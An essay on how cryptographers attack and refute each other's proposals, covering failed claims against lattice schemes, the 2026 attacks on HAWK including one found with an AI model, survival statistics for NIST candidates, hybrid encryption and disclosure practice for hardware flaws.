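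On the first day, D P (2024) asked in the NIST forum thread *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* whether the algorithm was valid and how much of a risk it posed. The next morning, Danilo Gligoroski noticed that q in the signature scheme Dilithium, about 8.4 million, is larger than the square of its dimension, and asked whether that was a serious threat. Zhao Yunlei of Fudan University replied that m has to be larger than the dimension by a factor of about log q. For the middle parameter set, that makes m² roughly 870 million, far above q, so Dilithium was safe too. Divesh Aggarwal told them both that this was premature. If the result was right, he expected improvements that would break most lattice schemes, and if it was wrong, the calculations didn't matter. He said they should check the proof before getting "overjoyed with the resulting inequalities".

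Nobody could test Chen's algorithm by experiment, because the quantum computers it needs don't exist. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, recommended suspicion of its claimed speed until someone could run it. Khattar and Yosri had replaced the quantum part of Yan's method with an exhaustive search, but Chen's algorithm manipulates a quantum state from beginning to end, so it has no separate search to replace. One of Aaronson's readers asked whether an ordinary computer could simulate a very small case. That seems unlikely, given the calculations that the cryptographer Nigel Smart published in his daily notes, *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. He found that with noise as low as Kyber's, Chen's conditions require more than 2^29 equations, about half a billion.

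The only way left to check the algorithm was to read through its nine steps, which used unfamiliar tools, including windowed quantum Fourier transforms and Karst waves. Aaronson asked the leading experts on quantum algorithms for lattices, and after a week none of them was ready to give a verdict. Few people understood both lattices and quantum algorithms well, so Hans Heum set up a Discord server to bring the two groups together. He expected about 40 people, but 400 joined in two days. Omri Shmueli posted a preprint on ePrint describing a mistake, but Chen answered on his website that it wasn't a problem.

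On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently told Chen about another mistake, in step 9, where the algorithm extends a quantum state over a larger range of numbers. This works if the state's pattern repeats at a particular interval, since copies of the pattern then fill the new range, but Chen's pattern did not repeat at that interval. Chen explained in the revised paper that counting vectors also reveals the error. The state before the extension combines p₁p₂⋯pκ vectors, where the p's are small odd numbers, and the extension should multiply that count by p₂⋯pκ. If the numbers were 5, 3 and 7, for instance, 105 vectors should become 2,205, but the formula in the paper still had 105.

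Chen added a note the same day, eight days after the paper appeared, saying that step 9 "contains a bug, which I don't know how to fix" and that his main claim no longer held. He thanked Wu and Vidick and left the rest of the paper online in case others could use the ideas.

### What made the answers quick

Eight days was fast for refuting a proof like Chen's. Aaronson remarked that judging a new algorithm, even a non-quantum one, often takes weeks or months. But when Lior Eldar and Shor announced a quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem in 2016, one commenter recalled, it looked plausible for only a day or so before Oded Regev, who invented learning with errors, found the mistake. A refutation can take an evening when the right person is willing to drop other work. Chen's paper took longer partly because no single person fully understood everything in it.

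Schnorr's claim covered numbers of any size, so Ducas could test it on small ones. His program found too few relations for a 40-bit number, which was strong evidence against the claim. Khattar and Yosri cite his code as agreeing with their own results. They published their code with adjustable settings so that others could try variations, because Yan and colleagues had given several slightly different formulas for the number of dimensions. Aboumrad and colleagues similarly complain that papers on the method are often vague about one of its constants. The claimants had not released a working program, which would have settled these details.

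Small cases can also make a flawed method appear to work. Yan's method succeeded at 48 bits, and anyone who tested no larger sizes would have believed it. A test needs a range of sizes to show the trend.

An author who concedes an error saves other researchers time. Chen conceded in a note, which ended the debate. Lars Ran did the same in a smaller case, withdrawing his estimates for SNOVA. Schnorr didn't concede, and two years later Aboumrad and colleagues were still running experiments to show that his method doesn't work.

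### What the false alarms cost

The press reported both quantum claims just before experts refuted them. The *Financial Times* article on Yan's paper appeared less than a day before Aaronson's rebuttal. The Quantum Insider's *Scientist Says New Quantum Algorithm Can Crack Key PQC Method* (2024) came out on 17 April, a day before Wu and Vidick found the error, and the same outlet published *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* (2024) on 20 April. Outsiders can mistake a week without expert objections for confirmation when the experts are still reading the paper.

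Some people also worried about more than the author had claimed. A lattice cryptographer commenting on Aaronson's blog as Vinod reported being "inundated" with questions about whether ordinary computers could now break fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Chen's algorithm would have threatened such schemes only once somebody built a large quantum computer.

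Smart spent five days working out what Chen's theorem would mean for four kinds of lattice scheme, and corresponded with Chen about its conditions. The theorem then turned out to be unproven, though Smart had learned which parameters would be exposed first if a similar attack ever worked. But the few hundred people with his knowledge cannot spend a week on every paper.

Readers choose what to read partly by who wrote it. Aaronson called Chen "a serious researcher" and contrasted his paper with the supposed proofs of a famous open problem that Aaronson receives every day, most of which presumably go unread. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, warned against this habit in Schnorr's case, saying in The Daily Swig's *Not so fast on those 'fast factoring' boasts* that a researcher's name shouldn't change anyone's view of a method with no practical evidence behind it. He was right about the evidence,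 but readers need some such shortcut to decide where to start. These three claims are therefore a poor guide to how quickly mistakes on ePrint get corrected in general. Each threatened something that millions of people rely on, and a wrong paper about an obscure scheme might wait years for a careful reader. Language models are likely to lengthen such delays, since they can produce a plausible argument much faster than anyone can find the flaw in it.

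A successful refutation can be hard to find later. Chen's note is on the paper itself, where later readers will see it. The objections to Schnorr are on GitHub, Twitter and a question-and-answer site. The ePrint entry for his July 2021 paper has no warning and still ends with the claim that it destroys RSA. Yan and colleagues built on that claim in 2022.

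## Why cryptographers attack each other's proposals, and how quickly

Cryptographers attack each other's proposals largely because the field counts a successful attack as research, just like a new scheme. ePrint has a category called "Attacks and cryptanalysis", and the attack on SIKE won the best paper award at Eurocrypt. Even so, someone may work on an attack for months and find nothing worth posting.

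Even an incomplete attack can earn credit. Léo Ducas, who had tested Schnorr's factoring method, helped design HAWK, a signature scheme that reached the third round of NIST's second contest in May 2026. Van Gent and Pulles, who worked at the same institute as Ducas, proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that anyone who knew a certain hidden symmetry could recover a key with roughly the square root of the expected work. They left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry, but an IACR journal still published their 12-page paper.

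Attack papers can be short because one flaw is enough, while designers have to specify, program and defend a whole scheme. The paper that broke the proposed repair of SIKE was two pages long. People also post early to secure credit. Two hours after Doge Protocol posted the news about SIKE on NIST's forum, the cryptographer Tanja Lange suggested a different starting curve. She had not yet read the paper, but she wanted the idea on record and credited to her student Jolijn Cottaar.

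Prize money also encourages attacks. Microsoft, for example, offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE. Judging by their titles, two papers in the Cryptology ePrint Archive's 2026 listing concern similar challenges. One is about claiming bounties on small versions of the hash function Poseidon, and the other is about attacking a set of McEliece challenges. HAWK's designers published a weakened version, HAWK-256, as a target, according to The Hacker News (2026).

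Many attackers also design schemes, so they know where one is likely to be weak, and a rival scheme's failure may help their own designs. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, for example, posted an attack on the cipher LILI-128 in 2001 and defended HAWK against a claimed attack in 2026. His talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes programming three new schemes with doctoral students.

### What the titles show

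The Cryptology ePrint Archive's *Listing for 2001* contains 111 papers. The table compares them with the 111 papers numbered 538 to 648 in 2026, which arrived over about two weeks ending in early April. Each paper is in one class, based only on its title. "Attacks" includes papers that study a method of attack or try to solve the hard problem that a scheme relies on.

| | 2001, whole year | 2026, about two weeks |
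|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 16 |
| – on the design of a named scheme or group of schemes | 10 | 3 |
| – on software, devices or deployed protocols | 1 | 6 |
| – on hard problems, or about methods | 5 | 7 |
| Comments on a named paper or scheme | 6 | 1 |
| New schemes and protocols | 48 | 54 |
| Everything else | 41 | 40 |

In both samples, about one paper in seven is an attack, and there are roughly three new schemes for each attack. Classifying borderline titles differently could change any of these figures by a few, and with samples this small, the true share of attacks could differ between the two periods by several percentage points. But attacks were clearly a normal part of the field's output in both years, and the archive now receives as many in two weeks as it did in all of 2001.

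The targets seem to have changed since 2001, when most attacks were on particular ciphers or signature schemes. In 2026 more were on devices or on problems that many schemes share. Two weeks may not be typical, though, because earlier in 2026 the archive received breaks of several named schemes, including two by the same pair of authors.

Public replies were also more common in 2001. That year Steve Babbage posted "The COS Stream Ciphers are Extremely Weak". Two report numbers later, Eric Filiol and Caroline Fontaine answered with a paper whose title begins 'COS Ciphers are not "extremely weak"!', and Babbage then posted a second attack. Of the roughly 640 titles in the 2026 listing, only about four are plainly comments on someone else's paper. Some of these arguments have probably moved to forums.

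The count leaves out attacks with neutral titles, attacks inside papers that propose a new scheme, and attacks posted elsewhere. It gives an attack on a weakened cipher the same weight as a complete break, and doesn't show whether an attack was correct. It also doesn't show what share of new schemes are attacked, because several attacks may be on the same scheme.

### From proposal to attack

The delays below run from a dated proposal or claim to a particular answer, which was not always the first.

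| Proposal or claim | Answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's lattice algorithm, April 2024 | two readers find the error | 8 days |
| "Guessing Game" attack on HAWK, June 2026 | Saarinen's rebuttal | 10 days |
| Random starting curve to repair SIKE, July 2022 | Robert's attack | 11 days |
| HCTR++, an encryption method, 2026 | another cryptographer's note on it | about a month |
| SIDH, 2011 | Castryck and Decru's attack | 11 years |
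| Rainbow, 2005 | Beullens's laptop attack | 17 years |
| The signature scheme CFS, 2001 | an attack by Bardet, Lemoine and Tillich | 25 years |

The figure for HCTR++ is estimated from the gap between paper numbers 383 and 591, at about seven papers a day. The archive holds both the CFS proposal, paper number 10 of 2001, and an attack on it posted a quarter of a century later.

The three shortest delays are for claims that experts were already watching closely. Among the cases in the table, finding a new weakness in a design took much longer. The table also leaves out schemes that nobody has attacked, so the average delay would be a poor estimate of how soon a flaw in a new scheme is likely to be found.

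Contests seem to lead to earlier attacks. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists 47 NIST contest candidates with known practical breaks. NIST eliminated all of them except SIKE in the first or second round, although some of the breaks may have been found after NIST had dropped the scheme.

### The summer of attacks on HAWK

When NIST advanced HAWK in May 2026, it said that a primary challenge would be "a more complete understanding" of its "relatively novel security assumptions", as quoted by a participant in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Attackers therefore knew which part of the scheme to examine, and HAWK now had a real chance of becoming a standard. By the end of July at least five groups had announced attacks.

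Dao's *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (2026) came first, on 21 June. BUFF security covers extra guarantees, such as that a signature isn't valid for a second message even if the signer deliberately chose a bad key. Dao proposed an additional check but did not claim that it fully restores these guarantees. Four days later, ePrint received *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, subtitled "a Guessing Game", by Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026). Saarinen (2026) responded on 5 July with *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, and published his code and data so that others could repeat his experiments.

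The attack that ended HAWK's candidacy came from the AI company Anthropic and used the symmetry that Van Gent and Pulles had described. HAWK's public key is a disguised form of the lattice of all points with whole-number coordinates, and the secret key undoes the disguise. A symmetry is a movement that maps the lattice onto itself. In two dimensions, for example, swapping the coordinates leaves (1, 1) unchanged and sends (1, −1) to its negative, (−1, 1). If you know a symmetry like this in a larger lattice, you can separate the vectors it leaves unchanged from those it reverses, and work in about half as many dimensions. The computation needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the number of bits of security.

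The disguise hides these symmetries. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, showed how to find one by looking for a shortest vector in another lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for use, an attacker could then recover the key by finding shortest vectors in 257 dimensions, which is still too much work to carry out. On the HAWK-256 challenge, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 to 2^38, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The program recovered working signing keys for two challenge keys within hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

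Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June and announced it on NIST's forum on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result there within about five hours and that the team withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. ePrint received the paper on 3 August, five days after HAWK left the contest.

Ducas said that HAWK was not completely broken, but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he added that three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

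Cryptographers also use less formal channels, such as Twitter for Pope's SIKE program, Discord for Chen's paper and a short conference talk for Ran's attack on Oil and Vinegar. The day after the HAWK announcement, Matthew Green explained it to a wider audience in his blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). In a comment there, a reader pointed to a debate on IACR's discussion site about what AI means for the association.

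### What AI systems have found

Anthropic says that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the HAWK attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly helped with organisation. Several copies of the model worked together, and one had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

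Anthropic sells Claude, so the designers' decision to withdraw is better evidence than the company's own description. The model also had a good starting point. Van Gent thinks his work with Pulles lacked only one modest step, and Ducas considers finding the right direction harder than taking the last step. Leiden University says a human reached similar results later that week, probably referring to *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which ePrint received two days after Anthropic's announcement. Another team had attacked HAWK by a different route with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

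Fluri and colleagues tested AI systems on many more schemes. Each system got a scheme's source code and had to write a program that wins a security game, for example by recovering a key. An automatic checker then reran the program with fresh random values, so no expert had to judge the answer. Five models each broke between 32 and 42 of 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The models may have memorized some of these attacks from published papers, although their logs also contain different attacks and variants of the known ones.

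The other 142 schemes had no published practical attack. Each model broke between six and twelve of them at full strength. Two models independently found how to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme from an earlier NIST contest, and one found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an early post-quantum candidate. Fluri and colleagues believe both findings are new. Some other successes relied on details that a specification had left vague. The models broke more schemes when these were scaled down, but some of the scaled-down versions had accidental bugs. Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 broke the most schemes with known attacks, but others can run the same tests.

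These results make it easier to examine obscure schemes that no specialist has time for. A hundred thousand dollars is twice Microsoft's larger SIKE prize, but a company can spend it without persuading an expert to spend months on the work. Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA, which it says runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It announced the attack in July without publishing the details.

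An attack too large to run is much harder to check. Mythos also improved an attack on a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. The older attack tried 256 possibilities at one stage, and the model found a test that gives the same result for all of them. The test adds work, but other changes reduce the work, and Anthropic estimates that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster. It still needs about 2^89 operations and the encryptions of 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

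The model's first runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing to find, and the researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. Developing the attack then took about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic also consulted academics. Green still doubts how much faster the attack would be once every detail was worked out, and he warns that models are better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones.

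## What surviving public attack does and does not show

The first runs of Anthropic's model on AES found nothing, yet there was an attack to find. Anyone who relies on a scheme has to draw some conclusion from failures like these, because nobody can prove that no attack exists. The usual argument is that many able people have tried to break the scheme and failed, so it is probably secure. It needs four premises:

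1. People really tried.
2. They had the tools that a successful attack needs.
3. Anyone who succeeded would have published the attack.
4. The future will resemble the past.

SIKE is the difficult case for this argument. One of its designers made the argument carefully and in public, and about a year later a program that computed SIKE keys was publicly available.

### A decade without damage

In *The Case for SIKE*, Costello (2021) marked the tenth anniversary of SIDH, the key exchange inside SIKE, with ten points in its defence. He warned readers that he had "a strong partisan bias". His main evidence was a comparison of SIDH's first decade with those of older problems. Three years after Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, a new algorithm would have broken their suggested parameter sizes. A 1988 attack cut the work needed to break McEliece's original parameters by a factor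 of about 2,000. The designers of NTRU, a lattice scheme, had to enlarge their parameters before their paper was published.

No attack had weakened SIDH in its first ten years. The best known attack turned out to need so much memory that SIKE's designers reduced their smallest prime from 503 bits to 434, and a later study suggested 377. Costello argued that a problem's age matters less than the time since anyone last improved the best attack.

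Costello's facts were right. He could even quote Daniel Bernstein, who said in 2020 that SIKE scared him because it was so new, but also counted it among only three remaining candidates that had lost no security during the contest. Costello's two prize challenges were also a good idea. He chose sizes that a real breakthrough would make solvable, and urged rival teams to publish similar targets. In their Eurocrypt talk, Castryck and Decru reported solving the two challenges in 55 and 85 seconds.

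He inferred too much from the studies he cited. Several of them had worked out how much computation the known attack, a search from both ends, would take. That attack doesn't use the extra points that Alice and Bob publish, so showing that it is slow doesn't show that no other attack would work.

Costello also thought that an hour-long talk could bring an audience up to date on how to attack SIKE, whereas attacks on lattices kept changing and only a handful of people fully understood them. He counted this in SIKE's favour, but the known attacks would also fit into an hour if few people had worked on them. He guessed that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the lattice problem than SIKE's, which he saw as an obstacle to adoption but which was also a reason to expect fewer people to attack SIKE.

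Public attacks have gradually weakened discrete logarithms, factoring, McEliece and NTRU, but all four still resist ordinary computers at larger sizes, while SIKE does not at any practical size. These few cases don't establish a general rule, but when a scheme loses a few bits of security every few years, you at least know that somebody is attacking it.

### The warnings about the extra points

Some of Costello's colleagues felt that SIDH would be purer without the extra points, but he saw the points as a success. By then cryptographers had been finding ways to exploit them for five years.

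*Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants*, by de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues, traces the warnings back to 2016. That year Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti described an attack in which someone sends Alice altered points and learns a little of her secret from whether each key exchange succeeds. SIKE included a standard defence against this. Petit's 2017 attack needed no contact with Alice, but it worked only if the degree of one secret walk had more than four times as many digits as the degree of the other.

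In 2021, de Quehen and colleagues reduced that ratio to about three for a walk as long as SIKE's. They also had a slower attack at a ratio of about two, which was still faster than the general search. They broke a version of SIDH for groups of six or more people, though its designers had thought Petit's method would matter only for groups of 400 or more. An early version of the paper, *Weak instances of SIDH variants under improved torsion-point attacks* (Kutas, Martindale and colleagues, 2020), had already pointed out that SIDH's security does not rest on the pure isogeny problem.

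In SIKE the ratio is one. The slides for *M-SIDH and MD-SIDH*, a proposed repair, list four attacks of this kind between 2016 and 2022 that did not break SIKE. You could read that list as four failures or as steady progress towards breaking it. Costello took the first view, but qualified it by writing that the attacks gave no improvement "at present".

People had tried to go further. *How to not break SIDH* (Martindale and Panny, 2019) described several natural attacks on SIKE and explained why each seemed to fail, to save others the time. Three of the attacks tried to use the extra points. Most failed attempts go unreported, so a paper like this is unusually good evidence that able people looked for an attack. Costello quotes Martindale and Panny as thinking it "extremely unlikely" that Petit's method could work when the walks are equally long.

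"How to Not Break SIDH" may still be right about Petit's method, since the attack that worked used Kani's theorem instead. Three years after publishing her failed attempts in that paper, Martindale was one of the people who broke SIKE. So the attackers were able and willing to publish, but had lacked the right tool.

### How often NIST's candidates have failed

Estimating how often survivors fail requires more than one scheme. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, followed all 69 submissions that NIST accepted in 2017 and counted those with a known break by 1 November 2023. The right-hand column of the table includes only the breaks he lists as demonstrated, not those for which the computation required was estimated.

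| Group | All known breaks | Demonstrated breaks only |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 33 of 69 (48%) | 20 of 69 (29%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 12 of 48 (25%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| – kept by NIST for round 2 | 10 of 28 (36%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| – dropped by NIST | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Surviving the first year of public attack was some evidence that a submission would last. Bernstein and Lange (2020) say in *Crypto horror stories* that cryptanalysts had attacked eight of the 69 submissions by the end of 2017, within weeks of the deadline. Bernstein counts 21 breaks by the end of the first round in January 2019, about 30% of the submissions, and 12 more since. After the first year, the rate fell to roughly 6% of the survivors a year, but cryptanalysts still broke a quarter of them in less than five years.

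The number of broken schemes depends on what counts as broken. Bernstein counts a NIST submission as broken if somebody has publicly shown that the smallest parameter set of its 2017 version is easier to break than 128-bit AES. By this rule the signature scheme Picnic is broken, although its designers repaired it and NIST kept the new version. Rainbow is broken too, although nobody can run the attacks on its larger parameter sets. The count would be lower if it included only schemes that larger parameters or a small repair could not save.

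In doubtful cases Bernstein assumes that a scheme is safe. An attack on HiMQ-3 takes about 2^110 operations in a finite field, but he doesn't count the scheme as a failure because it's unclear whether that is less work than searching for an AES key. He does count the encryption scheme EMBLEM, because he estimates the best attack on it at between 2^96 and 2^136, and even the upper figure is below the target of 2^143. He warns repeatedly that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

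The candidates that NIST chose have done worse than those it dropped. If each scheme failed independently, a random choice of 28 of the 48 would do this badly less than 1% of the time. But as Bernstein notes, the failures weren't independent. One paper broke four of NIST's choices and another broke two, so the ten breaks come from about six lines of attack. The gap also nearly disappears if only demonstrated breaks are counted.

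The rest of the gap may be due to NIST's preferences. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed, and that faster schemes may be less secure. He also suggests that cryptanalysts pay more attention to the schemes NIST selects, in which case some of the 20 it dropped may look safe because few people are still trying to break them. Six new breaks among those 20, with none among the 28, would be enough to make NIST's choices look better than the whole group of 48.

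Some methods of attack can also get less attention than others. NIST runs the contest because of quantum computers, yet none of the 33 breaks needs one. The submissions may all be safe from quantum attacks, or such attacks may be too hard to find. Bernstein suspects that NIST's rules also discouraged people from looking, because a non-quantum attack was usually closer to the threshold for a break. He cites a 2020 paper on a lattice algorithm with a potentially faster quantum version. According to the paper, this version did not endanger any claimed security level, and nobody worked out in detail what resources such an attack would need until three years later.

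### The same ten years with many attackers or few

A small calculation shows how much attention matters. Suppose that half of all new schemes have a serious flaw, which is close to the 48% that Bernstein found. Take 200 schemes, 100 sound and 100 flawed, and leave them in public for ten years. A sound scheme always survives. A flawed one survives unless somebody finds the flaw and publishes it. If s is the share of sound schemes at the start and d is the chance that a flaw comes to light, then

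P(sound, given that it survived) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d)).

| What happened in the ten years | Flaws found | Flaws left | Sound schemes among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people attacked, and d is 90% | 90 | 10 | 100 of 110 (91%) |
| Few people attacked, and d is 10% | 10 | 90 | 100 of 190 (53%) |
| Many attacked, but half of the flaws need a tool that nobody has, so d is 45% | 45 | 55 | 100 of 155 (65%) |

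These surviving schemes all have the same clean record. That record raises the probability that a scheme is sound from 50% to 91% if many people have tried to break it, but only to 53% if few have.

SIKE probably belongs in the bottom row. Adding attackers helps only a little there, because even if they found every flaw within their reach, 50 flawed schemes would remain and the probability would rise no higher than 67%. Raising it further would require attackers who know different mathematics.

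A clean record also makes it more likely that a scheme has had little attention. Suppose you start out thinking that a scheme is equally likely to have had many attackers or few. Of the survivors in the first two rows, 110 had many attackers and 190 had few, so if your scheme has survived, the probability that it had few rises to 63%. It therefore helps to look for other signs that people have tried to break a scheme, such as partial attacks, solved challenges and papers about failed attempts. McEliece has almost half a century of these. Many schemes on ePrint have none, and for them the absence of a published break is very weak evidence that they are secure.

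The figures of 90% and 10% are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bernstein proposes studying how cryptanalysts spend their time and how the time spent on a scheme affects the chance of missing an attack. Even then, the results would describe only past attackers. He objects that no evidence could count against another researcher's model, in which every scheme is eventually broken, because its defenders can always say that an unbroken scheme needs more time. The opposite assumption, that attackers will keep finding flaws at the past rate, can be tested, but it may soon fail for neglected schemes because AI systems can now search them for flaws.

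### Attacks that nobody publishes

Academic cryptographers earn credit by publishing attacks, but an intelligence agency has reason to keep an attack secret, because its targets will change schemes once they learn of it. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers of DES, the US encryption standard of the 1970s, had known about a powerful attack method called differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. Until then, a cipher could withstand every published attack and still be vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis.

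Bernstein (2022), in *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, goes further and accuses the agency of deciding to sabotage DES. Outsiders can't tell how many unpublished attacks such agencies hold today, or whether any apply to the new schemes. In the calculation above, a flaw that someone finds and keeps secret counts the same as one nobody has found. The flawed scheme remains among the survivors, although one attacker can already exploit the flaw.

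### Using an old scheme alongside the new one

Engineers often guard against a hidden flaw in a new scheme by combining it with an old one in a hybrid. The two parties run both key exchanges and compute their final key from both results, so an eavesdropper has to break both. This protected the users of xx network's messenger when SIDH was broken.

Costello recommended the same for SIKE, and this part of his paper has held up. SIKE would have been paired with an older scheme, an elliptic-curve key exchange of the kind browsers already use. This would have added 55 bytes to a 330-byte public key and less than 15% to the computing time, because the two schemes could share much of their arithmetic.

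Bernstein thinks that anyone deploying a post-quantum scheme on the internet should keep an older layer of encryption alongside it. According to Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, he argues that so many proposals have been broken that "any competent engineering evaluation" would lead to this double encryption. In October 2025 he alleged that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were pushing for standards without the older layer. His engineering argument doesn't depend on that allegation.

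In a hybrid, the elliptic-curve scheme still protects messages if the new scheme is broken, but only until someone builds a large quantum computer, which would break elliptic curves. Someone who recorded messages protected by SIKE and elliptic curves could keep them and read them once such a computer exists. Combining two new schemes based on different mathematics, such as lattices and error-correcting codes, would give longer protection, but Alice and Bob would have to send larger keys and trust more new software.

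## When attackers publish at once and when they warn the maker first

A hybrid still protects its users when somebody breaks the new scheme, but most products have no fallback. If researchers break the chip in a car key, the owner can't switch to another cipher, and a published attack may help thieves before the manufacturer responds. Cryptographers therefore usually post an attack on a proposal as soon as it is ready, but tell the maker of a product first and publish after an agreed delay. Security researchers call the second approach coordinated disclosure.

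A proposal has no users to protect, so nobody has to repair anything before an attack becomes public. A delay would mostly hurt other cryptographers, who might spend the time building on the scheme or recommending it as a standard. An attacker who waits also risks losing the credit to a rival.

Attackers often show the designers a draft first, as Beullens did with the Rainbow team in 2020. Anthropic gave HAWK's designers several weeks to check its attack before announcing it. But several other groups spent those weeks working on attacks against HAWK when its designers already knew of a better one. If Anthropic had waited slightly longer, Mureau and Pellet-Mary would have had the claim to be first instead.

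### Who requires a warning

Few written rules in cryptography cover when to warn a maker before publishing an attack. ePrint's editors don't check whether authors have warned anybody. The 2026 call for papers from CHES, IACR's conference on cryptographic hardware, invites papers on attacks against real devices. It has rules on duplicate submissions and conflicts of interest but none on warning manufacturers.

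The 2025 rules of the Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference, *Ethics and Etiquette*, go further. Authors must give clear evidence that their work meets ethical standards, and the organisers may reject a paper that raises serious ethical or legal concerns. A separate section covers disclosing vulnerabilities, including design weaknesses in hardware. The conference adapted these rules from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose organisers consider 45 to 90 days' notice before publication sufficient.

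Software security has firmer conventions. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, cite an international standard from 2018 and the strict deadlines of CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University and Google's Project Zero. They say that software embargoes typically last a few months, but that researchers often wait longer if the flaw is in hardware, an operating system or a technical standard. The security company Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), says the usual recommendation is to wait 30 days after a fix is released before publishing technical details. Without a fixed deadline, a maker could postpone publication forever and would have little reason to hurry.

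### Cards, car keys and radios

Researchers have waited much longer than 90 days for some products, mostly because the cryptography was in hardware.

| Target | First warning | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIFARE Classic, a chip in transit cards | March 2008 | October 2008 | 7 months |
| Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys | November 2012 | August 2015 | 33 months |
| RSA keys made by Infineon chips (ROCA) | February 2017 | October 2017 | 8 months |
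| TETRA, a radio system for police and others | December 2021 | July 2023 | 19 months |
| Infineon chips in YubiKeys (EUCLEAK) | April 2024 | September 2024 | 5 months |

The first two cases went to court. NXP's MIFARE Classic chip, used in London's Oyster card and the new Dutch transit card, had a secret cipher. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the cipher and found they could copy cards. They told NXP and the Dutch government, and NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication of their paper. The court refused on 18 July 2008, citing freedom of expression. It reasoned that any damage would come from selling a chip with shortcomings, not from an article about them.

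Five years later, a court in London decided the other way. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham had broken Megamos Crypto, which stops a car from starting without the right key. They warned the chip's manufacturer nine months before they planned to present the attack. Volkswagen and the French company Thales then asked the High Court for an injunction, which it granted in June 2013. The judge was worried about theft and about the source of the secret algorithm, which the researchers had extracted from a locksmith's program sold online. After a settlement, the paper appeared at the same conference two years late, with one sentence removed.

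Both teams gave the warning that security researchers expect, and in each case this also gave a company time to go to court. A researcher who knows this might prefer to publish without telling anyone. Designers who post a scheme on ePrint can't easily use the courts to block publication of an attack, because they have already published the algorithm.

The ROCA flaw came from a shortcut in the way Infineon's chips chose the secret primes for RSA. The chips could produce only a small fraction of all possible primes, so an attacker could recognise an affected public key and factor it far faster than a normal one. Factoring a 2,048-bit key took at most about 140 years of processor time, which cost tens of thousands of dollars to rent from a cloud company. The discoverers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, warned Infineon eight months before announcing the flaw on 16 October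 2017, then held back the method for another two weeks. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* recalls that someone else reverse-engineered the attack within a week. Estonia, whose national identity cards used the chips, suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards in early November until their owners updated them.

EUCLEAK is a side-channel attack by Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab. Someone who borrows a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, and opens it can measure its electromagnetic radiation and compute a secret key. Yubico began shipping devices with different software in May 2024, before Roche published, but nobody can update the software on older ones. The five-month delay in publishing protected later buyers, but existing owners only learned of the problem later.

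The encryption algorithms in TETRA, a radio system from the 1990s, stayed secret for decades until the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted them from a radio. One algorithm, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, few enough for a laptop to search. In 2023, the standards body behind TETRA suggested adding a second, end-to-end layer of encryption. In August 2025, Midnight Blue reported that one version of that layer reduced its 128-bit key to 56 bits, so police forces and other users who followed the advice could still have been exposed.

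### Cases on the line between proposal and product

SIKE was a proposal, but in 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried it on real connections between Chrome browsers and Cloudflare's servers. It is unclear under the usual rule whether such an experiment makes a scheme a product. The ambiguity mattered little in July 2022, because the experiment, like xx network's messenger, had used SIKE only in a hybrid.

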